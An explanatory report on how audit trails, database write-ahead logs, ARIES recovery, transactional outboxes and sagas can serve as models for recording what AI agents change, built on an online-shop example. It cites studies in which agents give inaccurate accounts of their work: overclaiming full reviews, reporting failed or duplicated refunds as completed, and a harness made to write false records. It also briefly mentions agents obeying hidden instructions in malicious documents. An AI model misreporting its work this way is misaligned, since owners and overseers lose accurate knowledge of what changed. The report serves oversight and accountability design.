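# Audit trails, event sourcing and transaction logs as precedents for agent change records

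## What a change record is and which questions it answers

A change record is a lasting account of what changed in a system, who or what changed it, and when. Bank statements, Wikipedia page histories and write-ahead logs are change records. A write-ahead log is a file in which a database notes each change before it saves the changed data. People designed these records for account holders, volunteer editors and engineers recovering from a crash. AI agents have added a new kind of reader, someone who hands over a task and needs to find out afterwards what changed.

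An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by calling tools that read or change other systems. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which a large language model does the reasoning and the software around it supplies memory, multi-turn conversation and tools such as shell commands, file access and web search. A tool call is one request from the agent to an outside program, such as a database query, a file write or a payment. The state of a system is everything it holds at a given moment, such as the rows of a customer table or the balance of an account. An effect is a change in the world outside the agent, such as a new value in a row, a payment or a delivered email. A failed tool call may still have had an effect, because a call can fail before or after it does its work. The actor is the person, program or agent to which a record attributes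 a change.

An audit trail is a change record kept so that someone other than the actor can check what the actor did. In its glossary entry *audit trail*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires the trail to be sufficient to reconstruct a sequence of events from start to result. NIST's handbook *An Introduction to Computer Security* lists what an entry should contain: the time, the user ID, the program or command that started the event, and the result. The handbook also recommends recording each command's parameters, because knowing that a user tried to delete a log file is much more useful than knowing only that they issued a delete command. For sensitive data, it suggests keeping "before" and "after" versions of every modified record.

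*Controls for closed systems*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires firms that keep electronic records under food and drug law to use computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails. These trails must independently record every operator action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. A later change must not obscure the earlier entry.

### The shop

For example, the owner of an online shop might ask an agent to merge duplicate customers and refund orders the shop charged twice. The agent concludes that customers 104 and 118 are the same person and merges customer 118, who has three orders, into customer 104. It refunds $48.00 on order 7731 and emails the customer. It then tries to refund $20.00 on order 7802. The call times out, meaning no answer arrives within the time allowed, but the payment provider has issued the refund.

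The owner would want to know:

- which customers the agent merged, why it took them for one person, and whether anyone can separate them again;
- where the three orders of customer 118 are now, and what became of that customer's address and notes;
- whether the shop really had charged order 7731 twice;
- whether the $20.00 on order 7802 reached the customer, since a second attempt might pay it twice;
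- what the email promised, and to which address it went;
- what else the agent changed along the way;
- whose permission covered paying out money.

The agent might close by reporting that it merged the duplicates and issued one refund, and that another refund failed. This report would be short, clear and almost entirely accurate. But the refund listed as failed had gone through, so an owner who acted on the report would send the $20.00 again.

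### Seven questions

The owner's worries come down to seven questions that a reader can put to any change record, whichever system it comes from.

| Question | Property | What failure would look like in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Is every change in it? | Completeness | The record holds the merge but omits an address that the agent overwrote on the way |
| Who did it? | Attribution | The payment provider's log names the owner for refunds that the agent made |
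| Can anyone alter an entry unnoticed? | Immutability or tamper evidence | Somebody later changes $48.00 to $84.00 and no check reveals it |
| Did the effect take place, or did the actor only try? | Proof of effect | The entry for order 7802 reads "failed" although the customer has the money |
| Who allowed it? | Link to approval | The entry reads "approved" with no order number or amount |
| Can the affected person understand it? | Readability | The customer finds a line of ID numbers and cannot tell where the three orders went |
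| Does anyone read it? | Review | Nobody notices the mismatch on order 7802 until the customer complains |

People often confuse completeness, meaning that every event is in the books, with occurrence, meaning that the events in the books happened. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this distinction from auditing to agents. Looking up each refund in the agent's log at the payment provider tests occurrence. Finding a refund missing from the log requires checking the provider's list against the log. A log can also include an action but omit the details needed to reconstruct it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database call logged without its query arguments or the data that came back. The paper scores coverage, whether the action is in the log, separately from fidelity, whether the log has enough fields to reconstruct the action,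 and a shallow log does well only on coverage.

The question of who made a change usually has more than one answer. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing agents, separates who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it, and under whose authority it ran. Even a correct attribution doesn't show what the user intended. An agent may follow hidden instructions in a malicious document and make a call that its user never wanted. Under the scheme in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the record still correctly assigns that call to the user's delegation, since it ran under that authority.

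The NIST handbook offers two remedies for alteration: write-once storage, which prevents changes (immutability), and digital signatures, which only let a reader detect them (tamper evidence). Nian and colleagues grade records on a four-step scale: no protection, append-only (new entries but no edits or deletions), hash-chained (each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so altering one breaks the links after it), and signed.

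The record for order 7802 lacks proof of effect. Yu's design for an agent's audit trail writes an entry before each action, another after it, and another on error. For the second refund, this would produce a "before" entry and an "error" entry. Both would be accurate, but the owner still could not tell whether the customer had the money. An accurate record needs a third status, "unknown", besides "done" and "failed", and a way to resolve it later from the payment provider's data.

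Zhao illustrates the approval question with a constructed case. A firm states that a person approves every external email its document agent sends. The policy behind the statement requires a separate program, called an authorization server, to first issue a grant naming the recipient and the exact attachment. The agent sends one email to a press address after somebody clicks a confirmation in its chat window. The agent logs that confirmation, but the authorization server has no matching grant. Zhao counts the email as a violation, provided the server's log is complete for the period, because the confirmation shows only that the agent's interface registered an event under a user's account. Even a grant cannot show what the approver understood. The shop owner's request raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because "refund orders charged twice" permits the $20.00 refund only if the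 shop did charge order 7802 twice.

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured the readability of agents' closing replies in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*. They had eight models work for a scripted requester on research and business projects, and checked whether the requester could understand each reply from what they had already seen. Of 480 replies, 54% failed, mostly because they pointed to files the requester had never seen or used labels the agent had coined during its work. Among replies that followed three or more rounds of tool calls, 70% failed, compared with 48% of replies with no tool calls before them. A language model judged the replies, but its rate of agreement with the majority of five human annotators was within the range of the individual annotators' rates. The study covered replies rather than logs, but the reply is often all that the requester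 reads.

Different readers also need different records. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes separate views for them. The user would see important steps and current state, and the auditor would see policy versions and credential scopes. An affected third party, who in the shop is the customer, would see only the action that involves them, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the remedy. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) wanted an overview of an agent's work with the option to see the details.

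The last question is whether anyone will review the record. NIST warns in its handbook that even the best audit trail "is of limited value without timely review", and evidence on how often people review audit trails comes later. Nian and colleagues list five questions for an auditor: what happened, in what context, whether it complied, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The list covers neither review nor the affected person. They write for an auditor who has already decided to look, whereas a shop owner may have no auditor.

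### Why agents strain older practices

Most existing records are designed for an actor that is either a person with a login or a program that does the same thing every time. Agents fit neither description well. They also work across several systems in one task. The shop's merge is recorded in its database, the refunds at the payment provider and the email at a mail service, so no single log covers the job. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the layer that coordinates agents and organizations responsible for keeping trails coherent across them. A shop owner who rents an agent may not know who that operator is.

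Agents often act under a user's credentials. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), logs often make an agent's call on a user's behalf indistinguishable from the user's own action. It proposes a credential with separate identifiers for the person and the agent, so that each system the agent touches can log both. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes lending an agent a human's credentials as a common workaround that damages every downstream log. It is uncertain how common this damage is. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites, with the caution "if representative", a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which 28% of organizations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

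An agent also chooses its own steps, and it may choose different ones next time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure an agent's consistency by running it on the same task many times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task's consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in eight runs out of ten scores 0.36. The paper also compares which actions the agent took and in what order, and notes that varying sequences complicate compliance auditing. If the log of a conventional program is lost, an investigator can often run the same code on the same input to see what it did. The shop's agent might merge customer 104 into 118 on a second run, or find no duplicates, so anything not recorded during the original run is probably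 gone.

An agent can write a persuasive but false account of its work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve recent models to review sets of files, then compared each final report with the files the agent had opened. Even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as opening a file, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. Of those runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

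Customer service agents can also report work they haven't done. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined simulated airline and retail conversations in which the agent had failed at its task. The agent told the customer that the job was done in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail ones. In one case, it announced a $686 refund that did not appear in the database. The share was 3% in a telecom setting where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani thinks independent checking may explain the difference but wants to see more such settings tested before calling it the cause. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the experimenters withdrew a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system.

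### Who writes the record

Given these findings, it matters whether the actor or the system that made the change wrote the record. The shop has both kinds. The agent wrote its log and closing message, and the payment provider's system, which moved the money, wrote the list of refunds.

Actors' records are by far the more common kind for agents. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited sixteen frameworks for building agents and found that in all of them the harness, the software that runs the agent and calls tools for it, is the only writer of the record. To test how much a seal helps, they gave one harness a hash chain over its own log and then made it write false records in 28 runs, leaving out a reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the rest. The chain verified every time, because a hash chain reveals only changes made after an entry is written. When they compared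 the log with a second ledger kept outside the harness, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. That ledger covered what passed between harness and model and what the harness ran. It would still hold only a timeout for order 7802, since the refund happened at the payment provider.

Zhao proves that the actor's log alone cannot confirm a claim such as "every refund had approval". Suppose that in one history the agent makes two refunds, both with approval, and logs both. In a second history it also makes a third refund without approval and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, and "confirmed" would be wrong in the second. Signing the log doesn't help, because the missing refund was never in it. Refuting the claim is easier, since it takes only one authentic refund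 and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it. The argument assumes that the second writer is accurate and out of the actor's reach.

A system's own record has different gaps. The owner can confirm from the payment provider's record whether the $20.00 moved, but the entry will name the owner if the agent used the owner's credentials. The record also doesn't include the reason for the refund or anything about the merge. The owner has to check the database to find out what happened to customer 118.

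## Database write-ahead logs: changes recorded at three levels

The database that holds customer 118 already records the merge in a write-ahead log, which it uses to recover after a crash. The agent does not write this log. A missing entry could corrupt the data at the next crash, so database engineers have worked for decades to make the log complete. The log is probably the shop's fullest record of the merge, although the owner couldn't read it.

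### Why a database writes its log first

Graefe (2012) recounts in *A Survey of B-Tree Logging and Recovery Techniques* that businesses needed no separate log when they kept their data on tape. A program combined the old master tape with a tape of recent business events to produce a new master. If the run failed, the operator repeated it with the same two tapes. Disks allowed programs to overwrite a value in place, which erased the old value.

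A modern database also makes its changes in memory first. It copies rows from disk in fixed-size blocks called pages and writes the changed pages back later, in an order that depends largely on which ones it needs to clear out of memory. A crash erases whatever is still in memory, so the database can lose a change it has already confirmed to a user. Part of an unfinished change can also survive the crash if its page had already been written to disk.

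Suppose a database merges customer 118, who has orders 7412, 7563 and 7698, into customer 104. It sets the customer on each order to 104 and then deletes the row for 118. These four changes should form a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Without a log, a crash in the middle could leave order 7698 with customer 104 and the other two with customer 118, and nothing on disk would show that order 7698 had belonged to customer 118.

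The write-ahead rule prevents this. *ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) requires that the log records needed to undo a page's changes be on stable storage, meaning storage that survives a crash, before the changed page replaces the old version on disk. It also requires that a transaction not count as complete until all its log records are on stable storage, including the record of the commit, the point at which the transaction becomes final.

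With both conditions in force, the database can write pages to disk at any time. Engineers call a policy "steal" if it lets changes from unfinished transactions reach disk, and "no-force" if it lets the database confirm a transaction before its pages reach disk. The log also reduces the work of each commit. Postgres Pro's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)*, documentation from a company that sells a version of the open-source database PostgreSQL, explains that the database doesn't have to write data pages to disk at every commit, because it can redo any missing change from the log.

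### How ARIES recovers from a crash

ARIES, the recovery method that Mohan and colleagues describe, gives every log record a log sequence number (LSN), usually the record's position in the log, so later records have higher numbers. Each page stores the LSN of the latest logged change to it. If that LSN is at least as high as the LSN of a given record for the page, the page already includes that record's change.

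In the example below, transaction M is the merge, and transaction S is a customer's purchase of a mug at the same moment. The database crashes after writing record 50, before the merge deletes customer 118.

| LSN | Transaction | Content of the record | Page | Undo continues at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | M | Order 7412: customer 118 → 104 | A | – |
| 20 | S | Mugs in stock: subtract 1 | C | – |
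| 30 | M | Order 7563: customer 118 → 104 | A | 10 |
| 40 | S | Commit | – | – |
| 50 | M | Order 7698: customer 118 → 104 | B | 30 |
| | | *Crash and restart* | | |
| 60 | M | Compensation for 50: order 7698, customer → 118 | B | 30 |
| 70 | M | Compensation for 30: order 7563, customer → 118 | A | 10 |
| 80 | M | Compensation for 10: order 7412, customer → 118 | A | – |

At the time of the crash, the copy of page A on disk includes change 10 but not change 30. Page B went to disk early and includes change 50. The updated page C never went to disk, so the copy there lacks the mug sale, although the shop has already confirmed it.

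Recovery starts with an analysis pass. The database reads the log forward from its last checkpoint, a periodic note of which transactions are running and which pages have changes that exist only in memory. By the end of the log, it has a list of pages that may be out of date and a list of unfinished transactions, here only M. It also works out that the next pass should begin at record 10.

The redo pass reads forward from there and reapplies each change that the page on disk lacks. It skips record 10, because page A already has LSN 10. It applies 20 and 30, and skips 50. ARIES applies record 30 even though it belongs to a merge that never finished and the database will soon reverse it. Mohan and colleagues call this repeating history. It brings the database back to its exact state at the crash, with every logged change present exactly once, so the next pass can reverse changes without checking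 that they are present. Applying each change only once is especially important for a record like 20, which holds an operation instead of a value, because subtracting the mug twice would leave the wrong stock. Lomet, Tzoumas and Zwilling (2011), in *Implementing Performance Competitive Logical Recovery*, point out that comparing LSNs lets a database submit an operation any number of times and still execute it exactly once.

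The undo pass then works backward through the unfinished transactions, latest change first. It sets order 7698 back to customer 118, then 7563, then 7412. For each step, the database writes a compensation log record, which describes what the undo did and where it should continue. If the power fails again just after record 60, the next recovery repeats record 60 if page B needs it, then continues the undo from record 30. The database never undoes a compensation record, so reversing three changes produces three compensation records no matter how often the machine crashes. Some other systems of the time reversed the same change more than once, or reversed their own reversals. Mohan and colleagues write that this had caused "severe problems in real-life customer situations".

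After the recovery, the log still contains records 10, 30 and 50. Undoing the merge only added entries, so the log shows both the attempt and its reversal.

### From bytes to business meaning

The entries in the table are simplified. Engineers can describe the same change at three levels: as altered bytes, as an operation on the data, or by its meaning to the business. ARIES combines the first two levels.

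Physical logging records bytes. Shasha and Bonnet's (2001) lecture slides list the fields of a record as the transaction, page, offset within the page, length, old data and new data. Restoring a page only requires copying bytes into place. The disadvantage is the volume of data logged. Graefe explains that if a database moves a page's rows together to collect the free space, the log has to hold the complete page even though no row's content has changed.

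Logical logging records the operation, such as inserting a row with a certain key, but not which pages or bytes changed. The log is much smaller, and reorganizing a page needs no entry. Lomet and colleagues add that a second database can apply such a log even if its storage uses a different page size. However, recovery has to look up every row through an index, which must be in working order first, and it can't easily tell which pages it may skip. Graefe wrote in 2012 that commercial databases had not used logical logging. In 2011, Lomet and colleagues had built a prototype from SQL Server 2008 in which logical redo performed comparably to the usual method once the storage component logged a modest amount about its own pages.

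The usual method is physiological logging, which Graefe, quoting Gray and Reuter, describes as "physical to a page, logical within a page". Each entry gives the page number, so recovery can go straight to that page. The entry identifies the row by its key or slot number, so the row can move within the page. ARIES redoes changes this way and can undo them logically. Suppose one transaction inserts a row on page 10, and another moves the row to page 20 before the first commits. If the first transaction rolls back, the database finds the row by its key and deletes it from page 20.

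The semantic level records what the change means to the business, and often the reason for it. Database logs don't contain this level. The merge could appear at each level as follows, though the phone number is an invented reason.

| Level | Entry for the merge |
|---|---|
| Physical | Page A, offset 1204, 4 bytes, old `00 00 00 76`, new `00 00 00 68` (118 and 104 in hexadecimal); two similar entries; all the bytes of customer 118's row |
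| Physiological | Page A, order 7412, customer 118 → 104; two similar entries; page D, delete customer 118, with the row's old contents |
| Logical | In the orders table, set the customer to 104 wherever it is 118; delete customer 118 |
| Semantic | Merged customer 118 into customer 104 because both used the same phone number |

No level can replace the others. Row changes that show three altered orders and a deleted customer could come from a merge, or from an employee who corrected three misfiled orders and then removed a test account. An entry that reads "merged customer 118 into customer 104" doesn't show which customer's address was kept.

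### Undoing a merge the next day

ARIES reverses only transactions that haven't committed. While a transaction runs, locks stop others from making conflicting changes to the same rows. After the commit, the database releases the locks and others may change those rows. An owner who finds out on Wednesday that customers 104 and 118 are different people therefore needs a new transaction to separate them, and whether that is possible depends on what the record contains.

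The logical entry in the table is not enough to reverse the merge. If customer 104 already had two orders, all five orders now belong to 104, and the reverse instruction, "move all of 104's orders to 118", would move all five. Knowing that three of them came from 118 would still leave ten possible combinations. An operation can be reversed from its description alone only if different starting states always lead to different results. "Add 5" meets this condition and can be undone by subtracting 5, but the merge does not, because many different divisions of the five orders end in the same state. The old values show which orders to move back, since they include customer 118 for orders 7412, 7563 and 7698. Restoring 118's address and notes also requires a copy of the deleted row.

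Logging old values has a weakness too, because restoring them can erase a later, legitimate change. If the customer asked the shop on Tuesday to move order 7563 to her company's account, number 131, and the owner restores the old values on Wednesday, the order goes back to 118 and her request is lost. The same can happen with totals. If customer 104 had 40 loyalty points and customer 118 had 25, the merge made 65, and a purchase on Tuesday might have raised the balance to 75. Restoring the old value of 40 would remove the 10 points from the purchase, while subtracting 25 gives the correct 50. Rothermel and Mohan (1989) make the same point in *ARIES/NT*, which extends ARIES to transactions nested inside one another. When a database lets several transactions add to one value at the same time, the log has to record the operation, because logging old and new values doesn't work.

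A careful undo tool would therefore need the old value, the new value and the operation. It could move an order back to customer 118 only if it still has customer 104, the value the merge wrote. It could reverse totals by subtraction and leave anything that someone has changed since, such as order 7563, for a person to decide.

Databases also delay steps that would be hard to reverse. Mohan and colleagues didn't want to log the full contents of every file that a transaction erases, so ARIES erases a file only when the transaction is certain to commit. Graefe describes a similar practice for rows, in which the database marks a deleted row as invalid and a later cleanup reclaims the space. A rollback then only has to change the mark. The shop could likewise mark customer 118 as merged instead of deleting the row, and send the email only after the owner has accepted the refund.

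### Agent records at the same levels

An agent that operates a computer through its screen leaves a trail of clicks and keystrokes, such as a click at a certain point followed by "104". This is close to physical logging because the trail depends on the exact layout of the screen, as a byte offset depends on the layout of a page. However, the trail records the agent's input, whereas a physical log records what changed. Comparing files before and after the task is a nearer equivalent because it gives the changed bytes.

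A tool call with its arguments is a logical record. A call such as `merge_customers(keep=104, remove=118)` is short and most people could guess what it does, but like "move all of 118's orders to 104", it doesn't list the orders. The old values can't be recovered from a log of calls and arguments after the merge, so either the tool has to return each row it changed with the old and new values, or the harness has to read the rows first and save them.

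The agent's closing message, "merged duplicate customers", is a semantic record. It is the only one of the three the owner is likely to read, and the easiest to get wrong, as the studies of false completion reports showed. A reader could check it if it came with the numbers of the tool calls behind it and each call came with the rows it changed.

### Replay and determinism

Replaying a log of values is safe, because setting an order's customer to 104 twice has the same result as setting it once. Replaying a log of operations is safe only if each operation produces the same result as it did originally. The log must therefore record everything the result depends on besides the state of the data, such as the time, a random number or which process ran first.

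Graefe gives examples of how easily replaying a logged operation can go wrong inside a database. When a database cleans up a page, it usually removes all the rows marked as invalid, but it has to keep any that a running transaction has locked. A replay doesn't have the same locks, so it might remove different rows, and later log entries that identify rows by slot number would then point to the wrong ones. The log therefore has to list the removed rows. Some databases also save space by leaving the contents of a new index out of the log and sorting the data again if a disk fails. The second sort has to produce exactly the same pages, so it must run with the same settings as the first, and the database may have to turn off a feature that adjusts memory use to the current load.

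A language model doesn't meet this requirement, since it usually chooses its text partly at random. Giving the agent the instruction "merge duplicate customers" again therefore starts a new run instead of replaying the old one. The provider may also have changed or retired the model by then, and even a deterministic model could choose differently if the customer table had changed.

An agent's work can be replayed only from the model's outputs onward. If the harness saved each tool call with its arguments, a program could repeat the calls in order without running the model again, and some event-sourced systems also save the model's responses for this purpose. The calls must still be deterministic and safe to repeat. The database avoids applying a change twice by checking the LSN on the page. If a replay repeated the $48.00 refund, the payment provider would need a similar mark on the first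 request to avoid paying the customer again.

### Why the log is a poor audit trail

In his slides *The Wonderful World of WAL*, Momjian (2026) calls PostgreSQL's write-ahead log "basically a change-log for the database". It would be hard to find a more complete one. Omitting an index's contents loses no information, since the database can rebuild the index from the rows. But the log is for recovery, which doesn't require several things that an auditor needs.

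The first is time. After a checkpoint has written the changed pages to disk, recovery no longer needs the older part of the log, so PostgreSQL deletes the old log files or renames and overwrites them. By default, it keeps between 80 MB and 1 GB of log, according to *WAL Segment Files Management*, a page on InterDB, a website about PostgreSQL's internals. A busy shop could overwrite its record of the merge long before anyone complained. Firms often archive the log files, but Mohan and colleagues note that firms can discard the archives too once they have newer backups.

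An outsider can't read PostgreSQL's write-ahead log. Microsoft, which runs PostgreSQL as a service, describes the log's format as one made for PostgreSQL itself. The entries describe changes to storage, and many have no business meaning, such as those recording that a full page was split in two. A transaction's records can also be scattered among those of other transactions. Postgres Pro explains that these may even belong to other databases, since all databases on the same installation share one log.

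The log usually doesn't record who made a change or why. The fields that Mohan and colleagues list for an ARIES record are the LSN, the record type, the transaction number, links to other records of the same transaction, the page, and the redo and undo data. None of them holds a user or a reason. Rothermel and Mohan's extension links the records of smaller transactions to the larger one that contains them, so a reader could reconstruct which steps belonged to one piece of work, but the transactions are still identified only by number. Adding the database account name wouldn't help much in the shop, because a web application commonly uses one account for all its users, and the agent may well use it too.

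Some logs also lack the old values. According to *postgres wal*, a personal blog post, PostgreSQL's log contains only the information needed to redo changes. When PostgreSQL updates a row, it writes a new version and leaves the old one in the table until a later cleanup, so it can roll back without old values in the log. An auditor reading the log might therefore see that order 7412 now has customer 104, but not that it used to have 118.

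Finally, the log offers little protection against deliberate changes. Graefe states that a database must never modify a log page after writing it, but this rule applies to the software and doesn't stop an administrator with access to the files from changing them.

### Change data capture

Change data capture reads a database's changes as they happen and passes them on as a stream of messages, which other programs can read and store for longer than the log lasts. It can work in several ways, and reading the write-ahead log has the advantage that the application doesn't have to report its own changes. PostgreSQL calls its version logical decoding. The manual chapter *Logical Decoding Concepts* defines it as extracting all lasting changes to a database's tables into a format that people can interpret without detailed knowledge of the database's internals. Another chapter, *Logical Decoding*,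 lists auditing as one of its uses, along with copying data to other databases. An add-on called an output plugin determines the format of the messages.

In the shop, the stream would show one transaction with three updated orders and a deleted customer. This would be a great improvement for an auditor, since the messages contain table names and rows and the agent didn't write them. The messages may still lack old values. PostgreSQL always provides the new version of an updated row, but whether it provides the old one depends on the table's replica identity setting. The owner has to choose the right setting before the merge, because changing it afterward won't recover values that were never logged.

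The stream also contains no actor, reason or approval, and it shows the merge as four separate row changes. An application can add some of this by writing an extra row in the same transaction, with the task number, the agent's name, the person who gave the instruction and the reason for the merge. The row and the changes commit together or not at all, and the stream carries them all. The database guarantees that the application wrote the row, but not that its contents are true. If the agent fills in the whole row, the owner must again rely on the agent's own account. It would be safer for the software that checks the agent's credentials to fill in the names, so the agent supplies only the reason.

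A refund or email changes the shop's database only if the shop's software writes a row about it. If a row wrongly marked the $20.00 refund on order 7802 as failed, the stream would pass on that error like any other change.

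## Commit records, outboxes and saga logs: telling attempts from completed effects

Inside one database, a log entry called the commit record separates changes that took effect from changes a program only attempted. No commit record covers both the shop's database and the payment provider's, so the shop could record the $20.00 refund as failed when the customer had the money. The transactional outbox and the saga are two established ways to handle this problem, and several agent systems now build on them.

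### The commit record

In the crash example, recovery kept the mug purchase and reversed the merge because only the purchase had a commit record on stable storage. This method works because the changes and the commit record are in the same log. One write determines the outcome of the whole transaction, and anyone with the log can tell afterward which changes took effect. If the connection breaks just after the commit, the program that requested the transaction gets no reply, but it can reconnect and check the outcome.

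*When AI Agents Commit* (2026) applies this to agents. Each request carries a unique ID, and the database saves a receipt under that ID in the same transaction as the change, so either both are saved or neither is. An agent that loses the reply treats the outcome as unknown until it looks up the ID or repeats the request. Repeating is safe because the database returns the existing receipt instead of making the change twice.

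### Effects in another company's system

The shop can't put the provider's refund and its own record of it into one transaction. If the shop saves "refunded $20.00" and then calls the provider, a crash between the two steps leaves a record of a refund that never happened. If it calls the provider first, a crash before it saves leaves a refund without a record.

A timeout causes the same problem without a crash. The request may have been lost, the provider may have paid the refund but its reply was lost, or the provider may still be processing it. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) therefore distinguishes events in the world from what the agent's software has observed of them. The refund either happened or did not, but the software's observation of it can be "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown".

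They list three ways to go wrong while the outcome is unknown. Sending the refund again may pay the customer twice. Closing the task as though the refund had happened may leave her without the money. Reversing the refund by charging her $20.00 takes money from her if the refund never went through. The outcome of a transaction shared between databases can also be in doubt, but the databases run a recovery protocol that settles it. An outside tool usually runs no such protocol with its callers, so the outcome stays uncertain until the tool offers a way to resolve it.

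*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that software cannot always avoid a duplicate refund by checking the provider's list and resending the request only if the refund is missing. Suppose the shop's software always finishes the job within 10 minutes of a timeout, and a completed refund takes up to 2 minutes to appear in the list. If the request got lost, the software has to resend it within those 10 minutes to finish. Suppose instead that the request was slow and the provider carries it out after 13 minutes. Until then the list looks the same as if the request had got lost, so the software resends it and the customer receives $40.00. In general, if the software finishes within time *T* and the list lags by *λ*, any delay longer than *T* + *λ* produces a duplicate. Checking is reliable only if the provider guarantees a maximum delay and the software waits that long, plus the lag,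 before it looks. Few providers document such a limit.

Li also tested how agents cope, using LIMBO, a benchmark with six simulated services, including billing and email. LIMBO injected faults and compared each agent's actions with a ledger of the effects that had actually occurred. When just the reply was lost, six leading models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs because they checked before repeating it. When the request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying still caused a duplicate. Almost all of them had waited for the list's documented lag, but they counted it from the error, when the request had not yet taken effect.

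The duplicate rate was 13% for actions that no list would show, compared with about 30% for similar actions that the agent could look up. When agents could not look up an action, they usually asked a person, who in the simulation always knew the answer.

In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. The services were simulated and Li chose which faults occurred, so these figures measure how agents react to such faults, not how often the faults happen.

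### The transactional outbox

The transactional outbox avoids the choice between saving first and calling first. The shop's database gets an extra table, the outbox, for messages the shop still has to send. When the shop decides on the refund, one transaction updates the order and adds a row to the outbox with the instruction to pay $20.00, so a crash loses either both changes or neither.

A separate program, called a relay, reads the outbox, sends each message and marks the row once it has an answer. If the relay crashes after sending but before marking the row, it sends the message again when it restarts. The outbox therefore guarantees that each message is sent at least once, but a message may be sent more than once.

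An idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request, makes the repeats harmless. The first time the provider receives a key, it carries out the request and stores the result under that key. When the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result without paying again. LIMBO's billing service copies the rules of the payment company Stripe, so it returns an error if a known key arrives with different details, such as another amount. Li shows that resending the request with the same key until an answer arrives produces exactly one effect, whether the original request got lost, succeeded, partly succeeded, is still on its way or arrived twice. This assumes that the provider executes each key at most once and resumes a batch where it stopped.

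Every attempt at the same refund must use the same key. When every service accepted keys in one of LIMBO's experiments, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Among the runs with slow requests, agents reused the original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. In 56 cases they had sent no key the first time, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. In two cases an agent made up a new key for the second attempt, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both actions happened twice. An outbox prevents these mistakes if the shop's software creates the key and saves it in the row before the first attempt, so the agent never handles it.

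However, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that a provider recognizes a repeat only until the key expires, so a relay that comes back after a long failure could pay again with an old key. They add that the stored answer describes the outcome at the time, which may have changed since. The provider might return "refund succeeded" for a refund that the customer's bank has since sent back.

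A key is also useless if the receiving service ignores it. In LIMBO's standard setup, meant to resemble real services, only two of the eleven kinds of action that were unsafe to repeat accepted a key. Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for describing and calling them. MCP lets providers mark a tool as safe to repeat, but Trofimov and Novikov note that this mark is only a hint and supplies no key. The standard marks also can't express how to look up an outcome or reverse an action. When Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools from public MCP servers, one publisher accounted for 45% of them, and 47% of the rest had no marks.

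### Sagas

The outbox handles one effect at a time. For work that consists of several, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed the saga in *SAGAS*. They wanted to keep transactions that run for hours from holding up many short ones in a single database. A saga splits a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones that commit separately, so other transactions can run in between. The database guarantees that either all the steps complete or compensating transactions make up for the ones that did. Engineers later used the same scheme for work across several companies' systems, such as booking a trip, where no shared transaction is available.

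If a saga has steps T₁, T₂ and T₃ and the third one fails, the system runs C₂ and then C₁, the compensations for the two completed steps, in reverse order. The refund on order 7802 could be a saga like this:

| Step | Action | Compensation | What remains after the compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Mark the order as refunded in the shop's database | Mark it as paid | Any report the shop made in the meantime |
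| T₂ | Refund $20.00 through the provider | Charge the customer $20.00 | Two entries on her statement |
| T₃ | Email her about the refund | Email a correction | Two emails, and whatever she did after the first |

Applied literally, the scheme would charge the customer $20.00 because an email bounced. A designer therefore has to decide for each step whether a failure should make the system reverse the earlier steps or keep trying to finish. Steps that are hard to reverse usually belong near the end.

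The log has to support recovery in either direction after a crash. It needs an entry when the saga starts, when each step starts and ends, when each compensation starts and ends, and when the saga is over. It must also hold whatever the compensations need, since the program or agent that took a step may be gone by then. To reverse the refund, the shop needs the provider's refund number, the amount and the customer's account, so an entry that records only "refund issued" is not enough.

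ARIES writes compensation records for unfinished transactions, but a saga compensates for steps that have already committed and that other people may have seen and acted on. A saga compensation is therefore a second effect and doesn't erase the first. LIMBO counts a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it because, as Li puts it, "a refunded double charge was still charged." Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier who starts work on an offer that the buyer then withdraws, which doesn't undo the work.

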